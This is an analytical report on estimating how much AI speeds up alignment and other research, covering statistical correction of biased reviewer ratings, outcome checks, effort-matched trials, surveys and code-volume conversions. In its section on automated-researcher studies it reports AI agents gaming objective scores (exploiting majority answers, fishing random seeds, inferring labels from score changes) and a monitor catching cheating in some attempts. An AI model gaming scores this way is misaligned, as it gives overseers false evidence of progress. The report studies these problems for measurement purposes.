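Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated about 3.7 million comparisons with no true difference. After correction with a version of PPI++, nine common statistical tests reported a false difference about 5% of the time, as intended. Uncorrected tests did much worse, even when the judge agreed well with people. For yes-or-no ratings, they reported a false difference about 37% of the time with a judge whose Cohen's kappa was 0.81, which researchers conventionally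 call "almost perfect" agreement. Good agreement between reviewers and outcome checks would therefore not be a reason to skip the correction.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) used PPI++ to evaluate search results. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements of 60,000 queries to 30 human-labelled ones lowered the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about as much as labelling another 18 queries by hand would have. In a separate production test, the method used 100 human labels to rank three versions of a search system, and an experiment on live users confirmed the ranking. This is encouraging, but one correct ranking doesn't show that the intervals were accurate.

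The same algebra applies to human reviewers because it doesn't depend on who gives the ratings, but the error rates from these studies don't apply to them. People supply the correct answers in most of the studies, but in a speedup trial they make the errors being corrected, so the correct answers have to come from outcome checks.

Expert ratings are also much more expensive than AI ones, so a trial will have fewer of them to combine with each check. Arawjo estimates how many checks n would be worth without the ratings:

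n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)],

where ρ is the correlation between ratings and checked values in an arm. With 50 checks per arm, the reviewers in the example trial would make them worth about 63 in the AI arm and 73 in the other. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, and considers a judge with less than 0.2 not worth using. The reviewers score 0.63 for unassisted reports but only 0.27 for AI-assisted ones, so their ratings help least in the arm where the organisers know least.

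Human reviewers may also change their standards during a trial, and some will be stricter than others. The correction can handle both problems if it uses the panel's average error rates, but the organisers have to assign reviewers to both arms at random and draw the checked sample from all reviewers and all stages of the trial. AI judges can change too. Mozer warns that providers often update their models without notice.

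### How many checks a trial needs

Arawjo recommends at least 30 checks per arm and treats 15 as the minimum. The statistical methods work properly with that many checks, but the interval can still be very wide. In the example trial, 30 checks per arm with PPI++ would give an interval of roughly 0.72 to 2.16, which includes the uncorrected speedup.

Lee and colleagues report that about 200 checks can give an interval less than 0.1 wide, but their example is an easy case. Their judge has a specificity of 0.7 and accepts 30% of the answers, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the interval is cut off below zero. With the example trial's 45% acceptance in the AI arm, 200 checks divided equally between valid and invalid work would give an interval about 0.23 wide. The arm contains only 50 valid reports, so it could not supply the 100 needed for that division.

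The number of checks needed depends on what the organisers want to rule out. With PPI++ and the best split of checks between arms, about 54 checks in the example trial would give an interval that just excludes the uncorrected speedup of 2.14. Excluding a speedup of 1 would take about 168 checks, with two-thirds of them in the AI arm, and roughly half of such trials would still fail to exclude it by chance. An 80% chance of excluding it would take about 216 checks, or 72% of all the reports.

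A trial with many more reports but the same valid shares and reviewer accuracy would need about 115 checks to estimate the corrected speedup to within a factor of 1.5, and about 380 to estimate it to within a factor of 1.25. One or two hundred checks is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb for a rough estimate, and several hundred for detecting a modest speedup. Fewer checks would be enough if reviewers judged AI-assisted work more accurately.

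If each check took 103 hours, as projects did in the ideation–execution study, 168 checks would take about 17,000 hours, compared with 2,000 for the trial. Even at ten hours each, the checks would take almost as long as the trial. Organisers could first check about ten accepted and ten rejected reports in each arm, then use the results to decide where further checks would help most. Choi and colleagues describe such a two-stage design that keeps the estimate unbiased.

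### When the checks are wrong

All these methods estimate how many reports would pass the outcome check, which can differ from how many are valid. A replication can fail because of a coding mistake, or succeed because it repeated the original flaw. Suppose 90% of valid reports and 10% of invalid ones pass the check in both arms of the example trial. Then 30% of the AI-assisted reports and 42% of the unassisted ones would pass, and the corrected speedup would be 60/42, or 1.43. This is much more accurate than 2.14 but still too high.

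If the organisers know the check's error rates, they can apply the misclassification formula a second time. For the AI arm, (0.30 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 recovers the true 25%. To find those error rates, they need reports whose validity is already settled, for instance by a panel that spends much longer on each one. Choi and colleagues point out that checking more reports does not remove uncertainty about the check's reliability. If that reliability is unknown, a single result per report is generally not enough to determine the valid share.

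Checkers who make the same mistakes as the reviewers are worse than checkers who make random ones. If a second group of experts reads the same write-ups and makes the same errors, they will confirm every false acceptance and reject the same valid reports. The estimated error rates will then be zero, and the estimated speedup will stay at 2.14. Rerunning the code has a similar weakness, as the two agent-written papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues showed, so the checkers should test each report's main conclusion in a new way.

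### Work that is hard or impossible to check

Organisers will be tempted to check only the reports that are easiest to check, which can leave the corrected speedup wrong. Suppose half of the invalid AI-assisted reports concern crisp tasks, on which reviewers have a specificity of 0.9, and the other half concern fuzzy tasks, on which it is 0.5, so the average is 0.7, as before. If the checkers test only the crisp reports, they will measure a specificity of 0.9 in both arms and estimate a speedup of 2.19, the same wrong answer as with borrowed error rates.

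Checking mostly hard cases can mislead in the other direction. For one prompt in Crayton's experiment, 97% of the automatic scorer's positive labels matched the reference labels in a balanced sample, but only 63% did in a sample that deliberately included many hard cases. A sample of hard cases is useful for finding the kinds of mistakes reviewers make, but not for correcting the average.

Random selection is not enough if the checkers can't finish some of the checks. Suppose 16 of the 80 reports sampled from the AI arm are too vague to test, and 16 of the other 64 are valid. Replacing the vague reports with clearer ones would put the estimated share of valid reports at about 25%. But the true share in the original sample could be anywhere from 20% (if none of the vague reports is valid) to 40% (if all are). Even if the sample matched the whole arm exactly, the speedup could be anywhere from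 1 to 2.

Some alignment claims can't be checked yet, such as a prediction that a method tested on a small model will also work on a much more capable one that nobody has built. Organisers can separate the prediction from the experimental result, which checkers can test now, and apply the corrected speedup only to the result. They could also test a similar prediction with existing models, by giving researchers access only to a weaker model and having checkers try the method on a stronger one. This would show how often reviewers wrongly accept that a method will work on a stronger model, although their error rates might be different for models more capable than today's.

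## Comparisons that hold effort equal

Even if reviewers make no mistakes, a speedup estimate can be wrong when one arm of a trial has more time, better researchers or more computing power, because the ratings will reflect those advantages as well as the effect of AI. An effort-matched baseline removes these advantages, but it doesn't remove overrating. In the example trial, people in both arms worked for 1,000 hours, and overrating still raised the measured speedup from 1.25 to 2.14. A trial therefore needs both matched effort and outcome checks.

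### What to match

Working hours are the easiest measure of effort for organisers to match, but the hours available can differ from the hours used. The AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues asked to write research papers could check their remaining time at any point, yet one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline. The agent working on tabular data ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction in the remaining 110. Organisers should record the hours that people actually work in both arms, including time spent waiting for AI or correcting it.

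Random assignment balances research skill on average, although a small trial may need to pair researchers of similar experience first. Compute also needs a limit. For TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn gave human experts and AI models the same problems, with up to 40 hours on one GPU and up to 120 hours of elapsed time. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, blind to whether a person or a model had proposed them. However, an average run cost $9,123 with a human expert, including salary, and $282 with the best model. The experts also had 4 to 16 paid hours beforehand to read the literature.

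The number of attempts is harder to match. TasteVal compares a model's average over six runs with the best of at least two experts' attempts, which favours the experts. In a speedup trial, requiring the same number of attempts in both arms would hide a real benefit of AI, that each attempt takes less effort. It seems better to fix the hours and compute, let the number of attempts vary, and test each arm's final choice on data not used to choose it.

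Polishing time raises a similar problem. Someone without AI may spend a day of a five-day project on writing, while AI can turn rough notes into a clean paper in minutes. The time saved is a real gain, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can also raise scores through superficial fluency or verbosity. Requiring the same headings and length limit in both arms would keep that gain while reducing the effect of polish on scores.

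### Equal time or equal quality

Organisers can give both arms the same time and compare the quality of the work, or set a quality standard and compare how long each arm takes to reach it. RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks that Wijk and colleagues published in 2024, is an early example of the equal-time design, comparing AI agents with human experts at several time budgets. The agents outperformed the experts on short budgets but fell behind on long ones, so no single ratio could summarise the result.

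When both arms get the same amount of time, nobody has to report when they finished, and unfinished work counts against the arm that produced it. The drawback is that this measures a difference in quality rather than a speedup, which is a ratio of hours.

Holding quality equal gives a ratio of hours directly, but someone has to decide when the work is good enough. A benchmark score can settle this for a crisp task, but a fuzzy task needs a reviewer, and a reviewer who overrates AI-assisted work will accept it too early. Some people may also never reach the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn avoid this problem by using the weaker run's final score as the standard, so both runs reach it.

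They also report both measures. By the equal-quality measure, the experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this measure has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025. The equal-time measure, which compares final scores, has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023 and shows no acceleration.

The difference probably arises because scores rise more slowly as a project goes on, so a slightly better researcher reaches a given score much sooner. For the same reason, a small error in a rating can become a large error in the estimated hours.

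### Converting rating points into hours

To turn a difference in quality into a speedup, count a project of a given quality as one unit of output. Suppose that the average rating of unassisted work after h hours is

R(h) = a + c · log₂ h,

where a is the rating after one hour and c is the number of points gained each time the hours double. If AI-assisted work has an average rating of R_AI, unassisted researchers would need H hours to earn the same rating, where

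H = 2^((R_AI − a)/c).

Dividing H by the hours actually spent with AI gives the measured speedup. Now suppose that reviewers overrate AI-assisted work by b points more than unassisted work. The correct rating is then R_AI − b, and the correct number of hours is 2^((R_AI − b − a)/c). The measured H, and the measured speedup with it, is therefore too high by a factor of

2^(b/c).

The table below shows what this factor would be if b were 1.35, the further fall in AI ideas' scores in the study of 43 executed research ideas. It assumes that both arms worked the same number of hours and that the AI-assisted work scored one point higher.

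| Points gained per doubling of hours (c) | Overstatement, 2^(1.35/c) | Measured speedup | Corrected speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.41 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.00 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 4.00 | 0.62 |

These numbers are only illustrative, because the 1.35 points concern ratings of proposals, not full reports, and the values of c are invented. But the table shows that ratings are least useful for estimating hours when extra time raises them only slightly. The value of c does not affect whether AI helps or hurts. A one-point lead minus 1.35 points of overrating is negative, so the corrected speedup is below 1 in every row.

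Uniform overrating cancels in this calculation if it is the same at every time budget, because it raises a and R_AI equally. It did not cancel in the ratio of accepted reports. In the equal-quality design, the factor is 2^(b/c_AI), where c_AI is the number of points gained per doubling of hours *with* AI. If reviewers overrate AI-assisted work by b points, people can stop b points short of the standard, and the time this saves depends on how quickly the work was improving.

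### Measuring what extra time is worth

To estimate c, organisers could randomly give unassisted researchers 4, 8, 16 or 32 hours for the same kind of project, and have reviewers rate the results without knowing the time budgets. If the average ratings were 3.0, 3.9, 5.1 and 6.0, c would be about 1.

This would take 600 hours with ten researchers at each budget. If ratings at each budget had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of c would be about 0.21. For a true c of 1, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.58 to 1.42, and with b = 1.35 the overstatement could be from 1.9 to 5.0. For a true c of 0.5, the overstatement could be from 2.8 to tens of thousands, because the interval for c would almost reach zero. In that case the organisers could not usefully convert ratings into hours.

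Using only the 4-hour and 32-hour budgets would lower the standard error to 0.16, but it would not show whether the gain per doubling stays constant. The gain may well vary. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents write training data for other models, gave one agent 45 minutes per task and then 180. The agent's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, or about 0.18 per doubling. The gain came from adjusting the difficulty of the data, which the agent could only do by running the target model on its drafts. Scores may jump suddenly once there is enough time for a step like this. The weakest of the three groups of tasks also improved most, so c measured on one kind of work may not apply to another. These figures are for an AI agent, and c could be quite different for people.

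Ratings can also rise with time because researchers spend the extra hours on presentation. Checking outcomes for a random sample of work from each time budget would show how much the work itself improved.

### Studies that replaced ratings with scores

The two studies of automated alignment researchers from Anthropic's research programmes used objective scores instead of reviewers' ratings. Wen and colleagues described the first in April 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes the second, from August.

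| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels | Reduce ten alignment failures in small models |
| Agents | Nine, running Claude Opus 4.6 | Five per failure, running Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Agents' time | 800 hours in total | Up to 48 hours per failure |
| People | Two of the authors | 28 safety researchers, covering seven failures |
| People's time | Seven days | Up to eight hours per idea |
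| Feedback for agents | Unlimited scoring | A score for each method that passed review |
| Feedback for people | Scores while tuning known methods | None |
| Share of the gap closed by agents | 97% | 26% to 96%, depending on the failure |
| Share of the gap closed by people | 23% | Less than the agents on all seven failures |

Neither study matched effort. In April, if the two authors worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. Reaching 800 hours would have taken 2.8 more doublings, so the authors would have needed to close another 26% of the gap with each doubling to reach 97%. That is more than they closed in their first week, so extra time alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But the authors were tuning four existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and start from the authors' code. People with the same freedom might have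 done much better.

The researchers also gave each agent a different starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these directions, according to Anthropic, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human result of 23%. The 800 hours include only the agents' time, so a speedup calculation would need to add the hours people spent writing the directions, building the environment and checking for cheating. The agents' time cost about $22 an hour in computing and model calls.

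In August, the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea, and each person had eight hours. Those times aren't directly comparable, because the agents worked in teams of five and tried many methods, while the researchers submitted written plans and never saw their scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general capabilities, which a single test run might have revealed. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to pass the best human idea.

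The costs were unequal in the opposite direction. At $150 an hour, the human ideas cost up to about $5,000 per failure, while five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model calls. The $960 excludes GPUs and the time people spent building the system.

Another part of the August study comes closer to matching effort. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups performed about equally well, which suggests that the agents' advantage came mainly from repeated testing rather than better initial ideas. However, the agents could abandon the human ideas after giving them a fair try.

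### Errors that remain without reviewers

An objective score can still overstate how good a method is. In April, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On coding tasks, agents ran the programs to see which worked. Others tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest, or changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to infer the correct label. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Capping scoring requests helped only when the cap was very strict, such as about ten over hundreds of hours.

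The researchers disqualified the entries they caught and tested two of the best methods on new datasets. The top method still beat the human-tuned methods on both mathematics and coding. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

In August, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent retrained the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, and one of these reruns reached the top three. The top-ranked method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, which is good evidence that the improvements were real.

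The size of the improvement depended on what the agents were optimising. When they worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the text a model reads), their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others, it closed 2% of the gap and widened it by 12%. Even when the agents worked on several benchmarks, the highest-scoring method was not always the best. For deception, the top-ranked method scored 5.7 in a separate audit, on a ten-point scale where lower is safer, while a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4.

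These results also provide little evidence about tasks that have no score. Jaffe and Sherburn tested two models on versions of four TasteVal tasks that hid the scoring method. Relative to the experts, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency in using computing time fell from 1.12 to 0.54 when the scoring was hidden, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so it isn't clear how the models would compare with people under the same conditions.

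### Researchers who avoid working without AI

An effort-matched baseline requires people who are willing to work without AI. METR (2026) had trouble finding them for its second trial of software developers. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

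Leaving out these tasks lowers the estimated speedup, because they are the ones on which AI helps most. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take ten hours without AI and eight with it, plus one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. The speedup on all ten is 110/74, or 1.49. If the developer leaves out the last task, the estimate falls to 1.25.

METR therefore considers its estimate a likely lower bound. It also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

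*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates how much this selection matters. Adjusting for the missing tasks and developers gives a speedup of 20%, compared with an overall estimate of about 6%. The assumptions were chosen to favour a high speedup, so 20% is not a best guess.

A trial of alignment research could suffer from both this selection and overrating. They bias the estimate in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect the effects to be equal in size, so organisers can't assume they cancel.

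METR is considering having organisers choose the tasks, so that participants can't hold back the ones they would rather do with AI. It is also considering randomising people instead of tasks, which prevents the same problem, but more people may refuse to take part and the estimate becomes less precise. Its other options are shorter trials with higher pay, which might improve participation, and surveys, although developers' estimates of their own speedups can be unreliable.

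Participants in the unassisted arm may also use AI secretly, which *Principles and Guidelines* lists among the threats to such trials. If AI doubles output and they use it for a fifth of their hours, their arm produces 1.2 times as much as it would without AI, and the measured speedup falls from 2 to 1.67. Monitoring AI use or giving that arm computers without AI access would help.

### Comparing one model with the next

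If researchers won't work without AI, organisers could give one group an older model and the other a newer one. Multiplying the results of several such comparisons would show how much the speedup has grown over time. Jaffe and Sherburn use a similar chain to place models from 2023 on the same scale as current ones. They compare each model with the closest of three references and multiply the ratios between references. The chain can relate models to people only because one of the references is the human baseline.

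In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), comparing successive models without a no-AI baseline would have missed most of the benefit of AI. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks with one of 13 models or with no AI. Each year of model progress reduced the time per task by about 8%, a speedup of 1.09 per year, or 1.28 over three years. Access to a model, compared with no AI, raised base earnings per minute, which mainly reflect speed, by 81%.

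The 8% may be too high as a measure of progress between models. Merali codes the unassisted group as if it had a model from November 2022, so the estimate seems to include part of the gain from using any AI at all.

Rated quality stayed the same across models, at about 4.35 out of 7 on analytical tasks, although the best models scored above 6 when working alone. This makes differences in hours easier to interpret. However, the tasks averaged about 26 minutes, and quality might not stay constant in research projects that last weeks.

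Overrating may be smaller when both arms use AI, because the reports look more alike. But it may not disappear, because people's error rates also differed between two versions of the same model in the experiment on training with human feedback. Small errors also compound when comparisons are chained together. If each of four comparisons overstates the improvement by 10%, the combined estimate is 46% too high.

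Participants may resist using the older model. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes a blind trial that compared Gemini with a version customised for a company's engineers. Users who received the standard model felt that quality had dropped, and some looked for ways around the experiment. The choice of tasks can also bias the result. Tasks that are easy to grade are easy to train on, so new models may improve more on them than on the rest of alignment research.

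Successive comparisons are therefore more useful for finding out whether a speedup is growing than for measuring its size. Organisations that expect to need the size could record unassisted work now, while some researchers still agree to work without AI. They would have to keep the tasks private so that later models can't learn the solutions, and check the outcomes of the unassisted work as carefully as those of the AI-assisted work they later compare it with.

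## Surveys and researchers' ratings of their own speedup

When researchers refuse to work without AI, organisers can still ask them how much it helps. Their answers are also ratings, but of their own work. They have to judge what their AI-assisted work is worth, then imagine what they would have produced in the same hours without AI.

Outcome checks can correct researchers' judgement of their finished work, but not their guess about what they would have produced without AI. Suppose researchers in the AI arm of the example trial accept 90 of their own reports, as the reviewers did, and believe they would have produced 30 acceptable ones without AI. They will report a speedup of 3. Only 45 of the 90 would pass outcome checks, which lowers the estimate to 1.5. This is still above the true speedup of 1.25 because the researchers underestimated their output without AI. The 30 reports cannot be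 checked because they were never written, and a survey has no unassisted arm to compare against.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the gain in value were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question.

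METR asked respondents about value in three ways: how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to hire, and what fraction of last month's value they would have produced without AI. Someone who answers "two months" to the first question should answer "half" to the third, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the two sets of answers.

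It also gave each response points for contradictions, such as a gain in speed combined with a loss in value, and removed the 10 with the most points out of 359. This catches careless answers, but someone who wrongly believes that AI doubles their output can still answer every question consistently.

METR looked more closely at the seven people who gave at least two value estimates of 10 or more. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it is confident that both overstated their gains. It was somewhat suspicious of two others, whose descriptions did not match its sense of what AI agents can do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, although METR suspects that they increased the quantity of work more than its value. The other two gave too little information to judge. These checks suggest that very high answers are unreliable, but a few extreme answers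 barely affect a median.

The sample may be a bigger problem. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any subgroup. METR leans towards thinking its staff were more accurate because they knew about its earlier research on overestimation, but they may have overcorrected.

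### Why the gap from 2025 cannot simply be subtracted

That earlier research was a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, using data from February to June 2025. AI slowed them down by 20%, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). The developers believed it had sped them up by about 20%. On average, they overestimated AI's effect on task time by 40 percentage points.

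Correcting later self-reports for this overrating depends heavily on the scale used. If AI raised task times by 20% in the original trial, the true speedup was 1/1.2, or 0.83. If developers thought AI had cut task times by 20%, they perceived a speedup of 1/0.8, or 1.25, which is 1.5 times the true speedup. A correction could therefore add 40 percentage points to the reported task time or divide the reported speedup by 1.5. The two methods agree for the original trial but not for larger speedups.

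| Reported speedup | After adding 40 points to task time | After dividing by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 6.67 |

Adding 40 points can never give a corrected speedup above 2.5, even if AI does the whole task instantly. Dividing by 1.5 has no such limit, but the trial doesn't show that the error stays proportional as speedups grow.

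The people and tools have also changed. The developers in the trial used models from early 2025, and Kwa attributes part of their misjudgement to inexperience with AI. The trial measured time spent on particular coding tasks, while METR mainly asked survey respondents about the value of a month's work. METR's later trial can't be used to update the gap between perceived and actual speedup, because developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

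The old result is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. METR knows of no other study that compares a survey with a field experiment using the same people and the same measure.

### Polls inside Anthropic

Self-reports can also be biased towards understating what AI can do. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

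METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises the survey's design and follow-up. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 45% had to choose the same option. Anthropic told staff in the survey that it would use the results to rule a risk level in or out, and the table with the key question was about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five people initially gave higher answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. Asking only the people with high answers to reconsider can bias the result downwards, although METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard.

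One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for probabilities below 1%.

In a March 2026 poll, the median respondent among 130 staff from Anthropic's research teams estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the true figure was probably somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the exact question. It also calls the eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

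In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

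The fourfold and less-than-twofold figures are easier to reconcile than they look, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to

(researcher speedup)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45.

With compute fixed, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace. A speedup of 4, the median answer in March, would raise the pace by a factor of 2.1, so that answer needs to be only slightly too high to be consistent with the August judgement. But the exponents are uncertain, so this does not show that the poll was nearly right.

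The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Meanwhile, benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

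METR, which collected these figures during an 11-week investigation, treated the polls as very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's reasons were that staff had answered with little effort and that a gain for one person is not an equal gain for the company. The 12 and the 1.9 have different baselines, so dividing one by the other would not measure overrating. Staff compared themselves with having no AI, while the benchmark trend compares recent progress with a period when Anthropic already used some. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully examine METR's reasoning.

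Another approach is to ask what people would give up to keep AI. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep coding agents for three months. If output is proportional to headcount and the researcher would be equally happy with either option, 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without them, a speedup of 1.67. Respondents still had to imagine working without AI, but they may think more carefully when asked about losing colleagues than when asked for a multiplier.

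### From lines of code to research output

Kwa's conversion of Anthropic's code figures, published in July 2026, avoids asking people to rate their own productivity. It treats research output Y as a combination of code, q_c, and everything else, q_o:

Y = q_c^β · q_o^(1−β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI helps only with coding, and researchers divide their hours to get the most research done, q_o stays the same. Multiplying the amount of code by M then multiplies research output by

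U = M^β.

The earlier speedup estimate of about 2.8 uses M = 8 and β = 0.5. The value of β is a matter of opinion, since Kwa chose 0.5 as roughly the median of what people considered reasonable. A β of 0.3 would give a speedup of 1.9, and 0.7 would give 4.3.

The formula also assumes that extra code can substitute for other research work to a particular degree. Kwa tested this assumption with a more general model, in which σ measures how easily code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute (σ = 0.5), researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute (σ = 2), they spend more time coding, and coding only needs to be 4.8 times as fast. The resulting researcher speedups are almost the same, at 2.75 and 2.91.

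The result is this stable only because M = 8 happens to be close to e², or about 7.4, where the effect of σ nearly cancels. By July to September 2026, Anthropic's engineers were contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Using M = 45 in the same model, still with β = 0.5, gives a much wider range.

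| Ease of substitution (σ) | Researcher speedup if code rises 8-fold | Researcher speedup if code rises 45-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12.2 |

The new figure may also measure something different. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic's stock market filing does not define what counts as a contribution to the code. Code output is therefore an even weaker guide to research output than it was in July.

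Even for the eightfold figure, Kwa's preferred estimate is about 2.5, partly because AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. Allowing for that gives 2.33 to 2.66, before any correction for AI's longer code. But a speedup of 1.3 on everything except coding would raise the basic estimate from 2.83 to 3.22.

Kwa also worries that some AI-written code works perfectly but adds little to the research. People at METR use AI to write things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws a project's task dependencies.

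### When AI changes which tasks people do

METR's research on task choice explains how such work can inflate a speedup even if everyone estimates their hours correctly. METR distinguishes the tasks that people would do without AI (old tasks) from those they choose once they have it (new tasks). Under certain assumptions,

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

Uplift on either set of tasks is the time the tasks would take without AI divided by the time they take with AI. Uplift in value is the value of what people produce with AI divided by the value of what they would have produced in the same hours without it.

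In a more extreme version of METR's example of documents and pull requests, AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, while a document still takes an hour. The engineer again spends half of an eight-hour day on each. The work the engineer did in a day before AI now takes 4.8 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 1.67. The work the engineer does in a day with AI would have taken 24 hours without it, an uplift of 3. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, the value of a day's work rises by a factor of 2.24.

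The lower bound holds because, with AI, the engineer could do 1.67 times as much of every old task in the same day. If the engineer prefers a different mix, it must be worth at least as much, so value rises by a factor of at least 1.67. The upper bound holds because, without AI, the engineer could have done a third of everything in the new mix but chose the old one. The old day was therefore worth at least a third of the new day, so value at most triples.

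The assumptions in *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) are that people choose the most valuable mix of tasks they have time for, and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. METR adds that people must correctly judge how much AI helps with each task. If they use AI because it is fun, or spend time learning tools that will be useful later, the order can reverse.

The upper limit can be far too high when AI quickly does a task that would have taken too long to be worth doing without it. Cunningham and Whitfill call such tasks "Cadillac tasks". Suppose an alignment researcher spends 36 hours a week on experiments that AI does not speed up, and 4 hours having AI build a dashboard that would otherwise have taken 100. The uplift on new tasks is 136/40, or 3.4. If the dashboard is worth as much as six hours of experiments, the uplift in value is only 42/40, or 1.05.

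The mistake here is to treat time saved as a measure of value. This differs from overrating, because the dashboard works and the researcher's estimate of 100 hours is correct, so an outcome check would find nothing wrong. If the dashboard would instead have taken 60 hours, the researcher has also misjudged the unassisted work, and the correct uplift on new tasks is 2.4, which is still far above 1.05. A study that counts valid reports has the same problem if AI leads people to write more reports on minor questions, so reviewers need to rate importance as well as validity.

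METR's survey fits this pattern, since respondents reported a larger gain in speed than in value. Anthropic tried to avoid the problem in its March poll by asking staff about the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. If staff had followed that wording and answered accurately, 4 would be a lower limit on the gain in value. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think about their new tasks instead. For example, an Anthropic engineer estimated that 800 fixes by Claude would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on them without AI.

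Giving everyone the same task removes the effect of task choice from a comparison. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) did this and found that people with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. This design can't measure how much people gain by choosing different tasks.

### Estimates from alignment researchers

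Hardly any survey evidence covers alignment research specifically. METR's survey and Anthropic's March poll included researchers, but neither published a separate speedup for alignment. OpenAI reports that the documented time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through new hires and people moving from other work, but this figure measures effort rather than output per hour.

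One interpretability researcher works on parameter decomposition, which tries to split a neural network into parts that people can understand. The researcher published an estimate that 6 to 12 months of better tooling, without better models, could make this work 3 to 5 times as fast as it had been a year earlier. Two months later, the researcher lowered the estimate to between 1.5 and 2 times.

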